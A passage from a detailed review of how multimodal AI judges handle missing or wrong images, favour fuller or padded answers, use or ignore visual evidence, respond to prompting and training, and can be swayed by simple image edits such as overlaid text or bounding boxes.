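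Khanbayov and Kurban found the opposite pattern in four proprietary judges, which changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from another item. Four general-purpose open models changed 24% with a blank image and 41% with a wrong one. The results conflict most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 90% of its verdicts with a blank image and 33% with a wrong one. In MM-JudgeBias, the same model without extended reasoning had a BD of 0.445 with a black image and 0.862 with a wrong one.

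One study measures the share of verdicts that changed and the other measures the drop in score, but the choice of wrong picture probably matters more than this difference. Lee and colleagues draw theirs at random from a very mixed collection, so a financial report can be paired with a picture of elephants. Khanbayov and Kurban ran each of their datasets separately, so a question about a bar chart probably came with another bar chart. On 16 such questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 13 verdicts when the chart was blank and one when it was the wrong chart. Sixteen is a small number, and a yes-or-no claim about one chart can happen to be true of another, but a gap that large is hard to explain by luck.

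*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a similar difference in models that answer questions. The paper trains a model to tell the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. After training, the model no longer answered from blank images. The remaining errors came from wrong images of the right kind, such as a real scan other than the one the question was about, and the model also refused some valid images.

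The mean BD of 0.516 for wrong images therefore probably makes the judges look better than they are. In practice, a mix-up is more likely to involve two charts from the same report than two unrelated images, and no test in MM-JudgeBias covers the harder case of similar images.

These results also limit what a black-image test can show. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that a judge that reacts strongly to no image but weakly to a wrong one is responding to whether a picture is present, not to what it shows. On 100 chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 95% of its verdicts when the chart was blank. With the real chart, it scored a correct explanation above one with a planted visual error only 21% of the time.

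### Differences between models

The best and worst of the well-known judges differ mostly in how they treat damaged evidence.

| Judge | Black image | No query | Neither | Wrong image | Mean BC, four harmless changes | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.858 |
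| o3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.616 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are almost equally stable, and both give a 1 when the query is wrong. They differ only when parts are missing or the image is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro ties with Gemini 3 Pro at 0.869 and does better when the query is missing (0.535). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ranked the questions, which might have helped it, but Claude Opus 4.5 came very close without that advantage.

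A judge's developer predicts its wrong-image score better than its general ability does. All six Claude configurations, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored above 0.80, while all five OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, scored below 0.34. Lee and colleagues suggest that training recipes explain the difference. The OpenAI models may instead have taken the prompt more literally and judged only whether the response addressed the instruction. Both explanations could be true, and the leaderboard results can't distinguish between them. Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

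Using a larger model helped little. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic scored below the 7-billion one. It was more stable under all four harmless changes but less sensitive in four of the five damage tests. This looks like the trade-off between stability and sensitivity described earlier, with the larger model's judgments changing less readily in general. Among the Qwen3-VL models without extended reasoning, the 8B version (0.738) also scored above the 30B one (0.678).

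Extended reasoning usually helped in the six models that allow a comparison, although the two Qwen models are separately trained versions rather than one model whose reasoning can be turned on or off.

| Model | Average without reasoning | Average with reasoning | Wrong image, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.86 → 0.91 |
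| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.757 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.65 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.738 | 0.655 | 0.62 → 0.53 |

The detailed results only partly support Lee and colleagues' view that reasoning leads a judge to examine everything it has received. Reasoning raised BD with a black image in five of the six models, most of all in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 0.113 to 0.391. It also made the Claude models much better at ignoring an unneeded picture. But it did not reliably help with wrong images, where four of the six scores fell, two of them only trivially.

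Qwen3-VL-8B is the exception in the averages. Its reasoning version did worse on almost every damage test, and the largest loss came when both the query and the image were missing, where BD fell from 0.913 to 0.412. Lee and colleagues do not explain this. Reasoning also made less difference than the developer did. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning beat o3 with it.

### Should the judge decline to score?

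One objection to the tests with missing parts is that a judge should be able to decline instead of giving a number. In the "N/A" experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues left out the refused cases, and the overall average fell only slightly: from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.647 to 0.605 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

The tests with missing parts changed much more. Qwen3-VL's mean BD on those three tests fell from 0.377 to 0.176, which would suggest that permission to refuse made it a worse judge. But the 0.377 is probably too high, because Qwen3-VL's original scores for the no-query and wrong-image tests seem to be swapped in the tables for this experiment and the prompt experiments, relative to the main leaderboard. With the leaderboard's order, the original mean is about 0.27.

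The rest of the fall comes mostly from excluding refusals from the calculation, although these are the cases the judge handled sensibly. The refusal rate is the share of cases excluded.

| Judge | Black image | No query | Neither | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 52% | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 16% | 51% | 96% | 45% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 5% | 4% | 20% | 9% |

The judges did not use the option indiscriminately. On the four harmless tests, none of them refused more than 0.5% of the cases.

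Counting each refusal as a full drop, as in the earlier calculation, raises GPT-5 mini's mean BD over all three missing-parts tests from 0.22 to roughly 0.57, and Qwen3-VL's from 0.27 to roughly 0.63. It does not raise LLaVA-Critic's. The objection is therefore largely right about missing queries for the two general-purpose models, which often detected the problem but had no way to report it.

When given a black image, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL mostly scored the description anyway, although they could have refused. GPT-5 mini refused only 9% of the time, and its BD is about 0.20 even with refusals counted in its favour. Qwen3-VL's BD is about 0.30. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because its examples of when to refuse mention an unclear instruction or response but not the image. A prompt that mentioned the image would be a fairer test.

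Newer models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tests models that explore a space and then answer questions about it, some of which have no answer. GPT-6.1 Terra rejected 84.1% of the unanswerable questions. Of the models tested, it came closest to the ideal of declining only when it had not found the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku declined 32% to 42% of the questions whose evidence they never found, and Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet almost never declined. In 37.4% of its runs, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. Answering was a reasonable strategy because declining an answerable question earned nothing.

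These models were answering rather than judging, so the rates may not apply to judges. But *Seeking in Space* recommends reporting willingness to abstain separately from the score, and this suits judges too. Lee and colleagues publish the refusal rates, which are more informative than the recalculated averages.

A refusal is also more useful in practice than a score of 1. Pictures go missing because an upload fails or a file path is wrong, and a 1 then penalizes the model that wrote the response for an error it didn't cause. If the judge refuses, the people running the benchmark can see that something is broken.

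Evaluators could also check the inputs before passing them to a judge. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) use a separate image-and-text model to measure how well a picture matches a question. They found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases, and that their check alone cut this to 7.5%. The check sorted pictures into related, unrelated, and blank or noisy with 83.5% accuracy. They designed it for models that answer questions, but it could also run before a judge, since it uses the question and the picture.

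### Telling the judge to inspect each input

Lee and colleagues tried two prompts that might make the same three judges more careful. The simpler one tells the judge to examine the image, the instruction and the response without skipping any. The structured one has the judge split the instruction into separate requirements, decide which of them depend on the image, and check the response against each before giving a score.

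| Judge | Original prompt | Simple reminder | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

The averages understate the structured prompt's effect. GPT-5 mini's BD rose from 0.111 to 0.372 with a black image and from 0.183 to 0.399 with a wrong image. But its BD with a wrong query fell from 0.995 to 0.852, perhaps because a judge that scores separate requirements can give an irrelevant response partial credit. Its scores became only slightly less steady, with mean BC falling from 0.916 to 0.889, so most of the gain with black or wrong images looks genuine.

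The structured prompt hardly changed LLaVA-Critic's average, but it changed almost all the scores behind that average. BD rose from 0.238 to 0.453 with a black image and from 0.420 to 0.630 with neither query nor image. Mean BC, calculated from the published averages, fell from 0.87 to about 0.74, and BC with text written on the picture fell from 0.864 to 0.735. The prompt seems to have made this judge more likely to change its score, whether or not there was good reason to. Random score changes also raise BD, so some of the apparent improvement may be instability. Anyone who adopts such a prompt should test it on harmless changes as well as on missing pictures.

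The original prompt may also have encouraged the problem, because it stated that an image was given, which was misleading when the image was a black rectangle. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered much less accurately when they told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when the question only implied that there was one. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes a model more cautious.

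Better prompt wording has helped only partly. The structured prompt told the judge to penalise answers that failed to use the image where it was relevant, but GPT-5 mini still lowered its scores by only 37% of the possible drop when the image was black.

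## Whether judges use the image

Most judging is done with the right picture present, and a judge that overlooks a missing picture may still use one that is there. It is therefore more practical to measure how much the picture influences a judge's choice between two answers. If it has little influence, the judge may be unable to detect the relevant detail, or may detect it but fail to use it in the comparison.

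### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou and colleagues ran the simplest test. A judge compared pairs of answers to questions about pictures, once with the picture and once without, and they counted how often it chose the answer that humans preferred. They call the difference the *image reliance score*:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The study used 7,756 pairs from the 2024 MLLM-as-a-Judge dataset and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, a benchmark that includes only cases on which several small models make mistakes.

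| Judge | 2024 dataset, with / without image | Image reliance score | VL-RewardBench, with / without image | Image reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 / 65.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 / 57.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 / 64.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 / 53.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 / 62.5 | 2.8 | 59.5 / 55.4 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 / 53.3 | 2.9 | 44.8 / 42.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 / 60.0 | −1.0 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 2.5 |
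| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 / 65.5 | −0.1 | 56.0 / 54.1 | 1.9 |

The scores run from −1.0 to 4.0 points, and Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images".

That conclusion goes too far, because the image reliance score is a difference between two averages. It can be close to zero even if the image changes many verdicts, as long as it corrects about as many as it makes wrong. In the idiom study by Omar and colleagues, agreement with human labels shifted by no more than a point when the models received an image, although about a fifth of their labels changed.

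Khanbayov and Kurban tested two of the same judges case by case, editing the picture so that a planted error became true, as described earlier. Some judges react to any change in an image file, so Khanbayov and Kurban subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they only re-encoded the picture. The resulting *Verdict Grounding Score* is 0 for a judge that ignores the picture and 1 for one whose verdict always follows the edit.

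GPT-4o averaged 0.43 over four datasets and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.46. A judge that made almost no use of the images could not get these scores. Across all nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested, the edits changed 41% of verdicts on average and re-encoding changed 3.8%, so instability alone does not explain the changed verdicts.

The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of material. Khanbayov and Kurban wrote their planted errors to read as fluently as the correct version, so that a judge could detect them only by using the picture. They point out that in ordinary preference data, the visually correct answer is usually also the more fluent one. A judge can often find it from the text alone, so the picture adds little accuracy. A low image reliance score therefore partly reflects the test pairs.

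GPT-4o matched the human choice in 65% of the pairs in the 2024 dataset without seeing the images, so a good score on that dataset is weak evidence that a judge checks answers against the image.

### Preferring the fuller answer

A judge that reaches 65% from the text alone must be using something in the text. Zou and colleagues identify this as *informativeness*, the amount of explanation and detail in an answer.

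Informativeness was measured by giving GPT-4o the question and the two answers without the picture, and asking which answer was more informative, regardless of correctness. Ties were not allowed. Human annotators did the same for 100 pairs from each of the two benchmarks, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91 pairs from one and 94 from the other.

*Informativeness bias*, the gap mentioned earlier, is a judge's accuracy when humans preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues define *length bias* the same way, with "longer" in place of "more informative". In the table of results on the 2024 dataset, the "right" answer is the one humans preferred.

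| Judge | Accuracy when the fuller answer is right | Accuracy when the fuller answer is wrong | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

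GPT-4o chose correctly in 26.3% of the pairs in which the fuller answer was wrong, so it chose the fuller answer in the other 73.7%. It chose the fuller answer only 11.6 points more often, 85.3% of the time, when that answer was right.

By the same calculation, Phi-4-multimodal's preference dropped by only 7.7 points, although it has the lowest informativeness bias in the table. It favored informative answers less than GPT-4o did, but it was no better at detecting when the fuller answer was wrong. A judge that chose at random would have an informativeness bias of zero, so a useless judge can get a perfect score on this measure, as it can on Bias-Conformity. The measure therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

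This split also helps to explain the low image reliance scores, because a judge can make real use of the picture and still score low if the picture helps on some pairs and hurts on others. In every case, the picture helped more where the fuller answer was wrong, and removing it raised informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Suppose a judge had that 18.6-point difference and an image reliance score of 2, with the fuller answer right in 68% of pairs and wrong in 32%, as in the 2024 dataset. The picture would then raise the judge's accuracy by about 15 points on pairs where the fuller answer is wrong and lower it by about 4 points on the rest.

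### How far to trust the measure

Zou and colleagues treat human annotators as unbiased and note that the annotators' informativeness bias is zero. It is zero by construction: the human preferences are the answer key, so humans get 100% on both groups of pairs, whatever their weaknesses. If the annotators sometimes rewarded detail over accuracy, the answer key contains those mistakes.

Random mistakes in the human labels would also create an apparent bias. In most pairs the more detailed answer is better, so most wrong labels would move a pair into the smaller group, where the less detailed answer is labelled better. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, about 23% of the smaller group would be mislabelled, compared with 4% of the larger group. A perfect judge would then score 77% on the smaller group and 96% on the larger, an apparent informativeness bias of 19 points. If 5% of labels were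 wrong, the bias would be 9 points.

Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand before testing the judges. This should have reduced the problem, but they already suspected that informative answers are overrated, so they may not have been the best people to do the relabelling. In one published correction, the raters had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a picture, while Zou and colleagues favoured one that said there were too many to count. They are probably right in this case, since the picture clearly shows well over 27 flags, but it would be useful to know how many labels they changed and in which direction.

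The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty. When humans prefer the plainer answer, it is often because the fuller one contains a small visual error, which is hard to find. But difficulty alone would lower an unbiased judge's accuracy only to 50%, the level of guessing. All five judges in the table scored below 40%, so something must have biased them towards the wrong answer.

GPT-4o both supplied the informativeness labels and served as a judge. This could inflate its bias, since its judgments would probably match its own labels. The overlap is less of a concern because LLaVA-1.6-34B, from a different developer, had a slightly larger bias of 60.2 points.

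A more serious problem is that the judges were told to consider accuracy along with helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, but not that accuracy should come first. A judge that gives a lot of credit for detail is partly following this instruction. The instruction does not fully explain the judges' errors, however, because the human raters had the same criteria and mostly seem to have understood that an invented park name outweighs them. This suggests an easy remedy of stating in the prompt that a false claim about the picture outweighs any amount of detail. Zou and colleagues did not include such a prompt in their comparison.

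The pull towards fuller answers is therefore real, but 59 points is probably too high an estimate for GPT-4o.

### Length or information

Informative answers tend to be long, so the judges might simply prefer longer answers. To separate informativeness from length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair until it was about as long as the other. GPT-4o could repeat or reword the shorter answer's content but not add anything new. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by no more than five words.

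Controlling for length reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias on the 2024 dataset from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and reduced LLaVA-1.6-34B's further, from 60.2 to 36.7. Across four judges and both benchmarks, between 26.0 and 45.5 points remained, so a preference for length explains only part of the effect.

The padding makes an answer worse by adding repetition. The padded answer was usually the less informative one, and the human preferences predated the padding. A judge that penalizes repetition could reasonably choose the other answer, but this would count as informativeness bias. For such a judge, the remaining bias is an overestimate.

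Some judges, however, strongly favoured padded responses in a side test to MM-JudgeBias. Lee and colleagues added redundant sentences to 200 responses without changing their meaning. Five judges compared each original with its padded version, in both orders, and Lee and colleagues counted how often the judges preferred the original. The judges did worse on this test than on one that only swapped the order of two answers.

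This is fairly pure *verbosity bias*, since the extra sentences add no information. It is cleaner evidence than the 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 expanded the answers. Together, the two padding experiments suggest that judges can prefer answers that are longer but no more informative, as well as answers that are more informative but no longer, so telling a judge to ignore length would not be enough.

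Neither experiment adds information while keeping the answer fixed. The test by Cai and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer. In it, two newer models rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was attached. The results for GPT-4o and its contemporaries may therefore be weak evidence about the best current judges.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

If a judge misses visual errors because it is comparing two pieces of text, stating in text what the picture shows may help. Zou and colleagues first tried this by having the judge answer the question and then use its own answer as a reference.

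For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on the pairs where the fuller answer was wrong, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 65.1%. The judge had started to reject correct details because its own answer did not mention them. In one example, an answer identified a car as a Volkswagen and added that it was probably electric or hybrid, since a charging cable was plugged into it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written only that the car was a Volkswagen, and dismissed the added detail as speculation.

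Their second method, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the candidate answers, so that it covers the same details:

1. The judge checks each answer against the picture and corrects it. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 and the picture does not show the model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it cannot confirm the exact model. It leaves correct details alone.
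2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into one text, which Zou and colleagues call the anchor.
3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor, with the picture still available, and picks the better one.

BIRCH runs the first two steps in a single call to the model, so it needs two calls instead of one. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B as judge, the time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

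The last column below shows how much more often a judge picks the fuller answer when that answer is right than when it is wrong, the same difference calculated earlier for GPT-4o and Phi-4-multimodal. A judge that ignored correctness would score 0, and a perfect judge would score 100.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the fuller answer is wrong | Informativeness bias | Difference in picking the fuller answer |
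|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 | 11.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 | 11.5 → 37.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 | 13.7 → 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 | 19.2 → 35.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 7.7 → 16.3 |

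With BIRCH, GPT-4o still has a large bias of 44.8 points, but this figure understates the improvement because informativeness bias measures only the gap in accuracy between the two groups of pairs, and BIRCH raised accuracy on both. The last column shows that GPT-4o's choices depended about three times as much on which answer was right as they did before. However, it still chose the fuller answer in more than half of the pairs where humans preferred the plainer one.

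The improvement seems to depend on the anchor's content. The extra call alone does not explain it, since having the judge first write its own answer or a caption of the picture also takes an extra call, and neither helped GPT-4o.

BIRCH improved all eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points on the 2024 dataset and somewhat less on VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, which have weak vision, gained only about 3 points on the 2024 dataset. Such small gains are to be expected if BIRCH helps judges use the visual information they already detect, since it cannot help them correct errors they miss.

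The anchor can also be wrong. One question was about how many likes a TikTok user had. One answer correctly gave 5,200 million, while the other gave 5.2 million and described the chart at greater length. GPT-4o put 5.2 million in the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. The final prompt probably makes such mistakes worse, because it describes the anchor as reliable and accurate.

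To check the anchors more generally, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their correctness. The anchors from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those from LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two original answers. But GPT-5 is a multimodal judge too, and an anchor contains the details of both answers. A judge that overrates informative text might well have scored the anchors higher even if they were no more accurate.

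### Seen but not applied

Zou and colleagues argue that judges often pick the wrong answer even when they can answer the question correctly themselves. In one example, GPT-4o correctly read the heading on the left page of an open book when asked directly. When judging answers to the same question, it placed that heading on the right page and chose a longer answer that gave a photo caption as the heading. Such examples show that this error occurs but don't establish how often.

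In the study of perceptual judgment bias described earlier, Park and colleagues measured how often judges use the image. A judge that fails to mark down a visually wrong response may have misperceived the image, or it may have perceived it correctly and followed the response anyway. They call the second case response anchoring.

A judge's verdict alone does not show whether it examined the image or relied on the response. In one example from Park and colleagues, a response says that flask A contains nine green particles and flask B seven, and concludes that A has the higher concentration. A human gave the response 1 out of 5. A model judge wrote that it had counted nine and seven, and gave the response 5. It may have miscounted, or it may have copied the numbers from the response. A judge that they had trained counted nine and ten, and concluded that the response was wrong.

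This is why they also asked each judge the visual question directly, with no response to copy from.

| Judge | Prefers the correct response | Misperceived | Perceived but not applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Flex-Judge is an open judge trained to evaluate text, and Perception-Judge is the version that Park and colleagues trained further.

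Their conference slides describe anchoring as a bigger problem than misperception. This is true of the totals, clearly for Flex-Judge but only barely for Qwen. But the totals also depend on how often the judge perceives the picture correctly. For example, if Qwen answered 80% of the direct questions correctly, it would have failed in about 21% of the comparisons where it perceived the picture correctly and 70% of those where it did not. In that case, better vision would still prevent many errors.

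The table gives a lower limit for the first of these rates. Qwen misperceived the picture in at least 14.0% of comparisons, so it answered the direct question correctly in at most 86%. In 16.4% of all comparisons, it answered that question correctly but did not use the information in its judgment. Qwen therefore failed to use the right information in at least 19% of the cases where it had answered the direct question correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

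"Failed" can also mean that the judge gave both responses the same score, because Park and colleagues' formal definition counts a tie as an error. A judge that scores a tie has not penalised the visual error, but this is a milder fault than preferring the wrong response.

Park and colleagues also tested judges on responses in which both the visual description and the reasoning were wrong. The untrained judges could tell these responses from correct ones more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower when only the visual description was wrong and the reasoning remained plausible. A judge can detect bad reasoning from the text alone, without using the image. A benchmark whose wrong answers are also badly argued will therefore overestimate how much judges use the image.

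### What newer judges do

Khanbayov and Kurban's experiments provide a partial check on these results and include a more recent model. Besides editing the picture, they counted how often each judge, shown the original, scored correct reasoning strictly above reasoning with a planted visual error. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 63%, close to the 69.5% that Park and colleagues found with a similar measure.

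| Judge | Scores the correct reasoning higher | Verdict Grounding Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The figures are averages over four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 cases. A judge without access to the image would score at most 0.5 in the first column, and less if it gave many ties.

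Gemini 3.5 Flash is much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both measures, so newer models seem to make more use of the picture. VisualPRM-8B shows that training can achieve something similar in a small model. It is a process reward model, trained to check reasoning step by step.

These judges are still better at detecting an error in the original picture than at changing their verdict when the picture changes. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that, on the two larger datasets, the typical judge registers about 54% of the edits to details it could read in the original picture. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that the edited detail is the only part of the picture that affects the verdict.

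It is not clear why the other edits have no effect. The judge may fail to detect them, or it may detect them but give more weight to its prior expectations. Khanbayov and Kurban call this contested and cite studies on both sides. In one of their own experiments, they changed the values of bars in charts by different amounts, assuming that larger changes would be easier to detect. For three of the four judges, verdicts did not follow the larger changes more often. This suggests that perception may not be the whole problem, since size would probably have mattered if it were, but they treat the experiment simply as a null result.

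A judge that scores badly on these tests can still choose well. Khanbayov and Kurban also had judges pick the best of several candidates for chart questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong candidate 11% of the time, the lowest rate of any judge, despite its poor figures in the table. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time. Neither measure in the table predicted which judges would choose well, but there were too few judges to conclude that using the image is irrelevant to choosing well.

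### Training a judge on visual errors

To fix this, Park and colleagues train the judge on responses that differ mainly in whether their visual claims are true. They started from MMPR, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, and kept preferred responses that matched the correct answer. A strong model listed the visual details each response depended on, such as a colour or a count, and then wrote two worse versions of each response.

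The first version gets a visual detail wrong but keeps the reasoning intact, and the second adds a reasoning mistake to the visual one. If the correct response counts six cubes, removes two and gets four, the first version might count five and get three, and the second might count five and get two. Park and colleagues discarded versions whose final answer was still correct, which left about 3,000 sets of three responses.

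During training, the judge ranks the three responses in each set by scoring them. The correct response should come first, the one with only a visual error second, and the one with both errors last. The reward is in effect the share of the three pairs that are in the right order, so a perfect ranking gets 1, a ranking with one pair reversed gets 2/3, one with two reversed gets 1/3, and a complete reversal gets 0. An output in the wrong format also gets 0. The judge makes five attempts at each set, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

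This reduced Flex-Judge's overall error rate in the visual comparisons from 23.5% to 14.3%. Misperception errors fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors where the judge did not apply what it had perceived fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. About 70% of the improvement came from the second kind, where one would expect training in judgment to help.

Some of this may have another explanation. In both the training and the test, the wrong response is a rewritten version of the correct one, so a judge might learn to recognise signs of rewriting and pick the right response without looking at the picture. Running the trained judge without pictures would show whether this happened. Khanbayov and Kurban ran this kind of check on their own planted errors with five open judges and found no clear sign that the text alone revealed the errors.

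Agreement with human scores also improved, but an ablation suggests that most of the improvement had little to do with perception. Park and colleagues trained three versions of Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples each and measured how well their scores correlated with human scores on the 2024 dataset.

| Training | Published average correlation | Plain mean over the 14 source datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 0.303 |
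| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 0.332 |
| Pairs with visual errors | 0.458 | 0.328 |
| Sets of three with the ranking reward | 0.476 | 0.359 |

In the published averages, ordinary preference data accounts for 0.050 of the total gain of 0.072. Replacing it with the perceptual data adds only 0.004, and the ranking reward adds 0.018. The large gain from ordinary data is unsurprising, because Flex-Judge had learned to judge from text alone and almost any practice with images might have improved it.

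The last column shows plain means, recalculated from the results for the individual datasets. The published averages for Flex-Judge differ from these means, perhaps because Park and colleagues pooled all the responses before calculating the correlation. With plain means, the ranking reward accounts for about half of the gain, and the perceptual pairs do slightly worse than the ordinary ones. By either calculation, the perceptual data makes almost no difference when the reward stays the same.

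The perceptual data may be useful because the ranking reward needs sets of graded responses, which ordinary preference pairs do not provide. But Park and colleagues did not try the ranking reward on graded responses with other kinds of errors, which might have worked just as well.

The choice of average also affects their comparison with GPT-4o. They report that their judge matches GPT-4o at scoring single responses, with a correlation of 0.466 against 0.439. But GPT-4o's 0.439 is a plain mean, and their judge's plain mean is 0.350.

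Training on visual errors may still reduce those errors. Human scores on a general benchmark depend on many other things, so a judge could become much better at checking colours and counts without agreeing much more closely with human raters overall. The fall in the error rate from 23.5% to 14.3% is more relevant. But Park and colleagues report that rate only for the untrained judges and the finished one, so ordinary preference data might have produced much of the same improvement.

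## Judging generated images: edits, typical appearances and repeated runs

A judge of generated images rates how well each image matches its prompt. The judge sees no written answer, so fluent wording can't mislead it in the ways described above. But an image can contain writing, and it can look attractive or familiar without showing what the prompt asked for.

### What simple edits do to a score

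Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether simple edits to a picture raise its score. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 500 prompt-image pairs, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get bad matches as well as good ones, they changed details in many prompts before giving them to the image generator DALL-E 3, then paired each picture with the original prompt. For example, a prompt for three flamingos in a meadow could be paired with a picture of four flamingos in a rainforest. Two of the paper's authors rated the matches from 1 to 5, averaging 2.57.

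Hwang and colleagues edited each picture in several ways. They changed its brightness or mid-tones (gamma correction), added a black border, drew boxes around the main objects, or wrote text on it. The text was the words "Reference Image", a keyword such as "Cat", or the whole prompt. Pictures of people also got a beauty filter. The judges scored each version from 0 to 5. The researchers first tested eight judges, and the published version of the study adds o3 as a ninth.

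The table gives average scores for indoor scenes, where some of the largest effects occurred.

| Judge | Unedited | Brightness | "Reference Image" | Prompt written on picture | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 (+13.7%) | 1.10 (−3.1%) | 1.64 (+44.1%) | 2.05 (+80.2%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 (+3.1%) | 1.75 (−1.7%) | 1.89 (+6.2%) | 2.01 (+13.2%) |
| o3 | 1.20 | 1.27 (+5.0%) | 1.34 (+10.5%) | 1.36 (+12.7%) | 1.41 (+16.6%) |
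| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 (+1.9%) | 2.95 (0.0%) | 3.17 (+7.5%) | 2.92 (−0.7%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 (+12.3%) | 1.51 (+36.6%) | 2.30 (+107.5%) | 1.42 (+28.4%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.51 | 4.52 (+0.1%) | 4.44 (−1.8%) | 4.73 (+4.8%) | 4.33 (−4.1%) |

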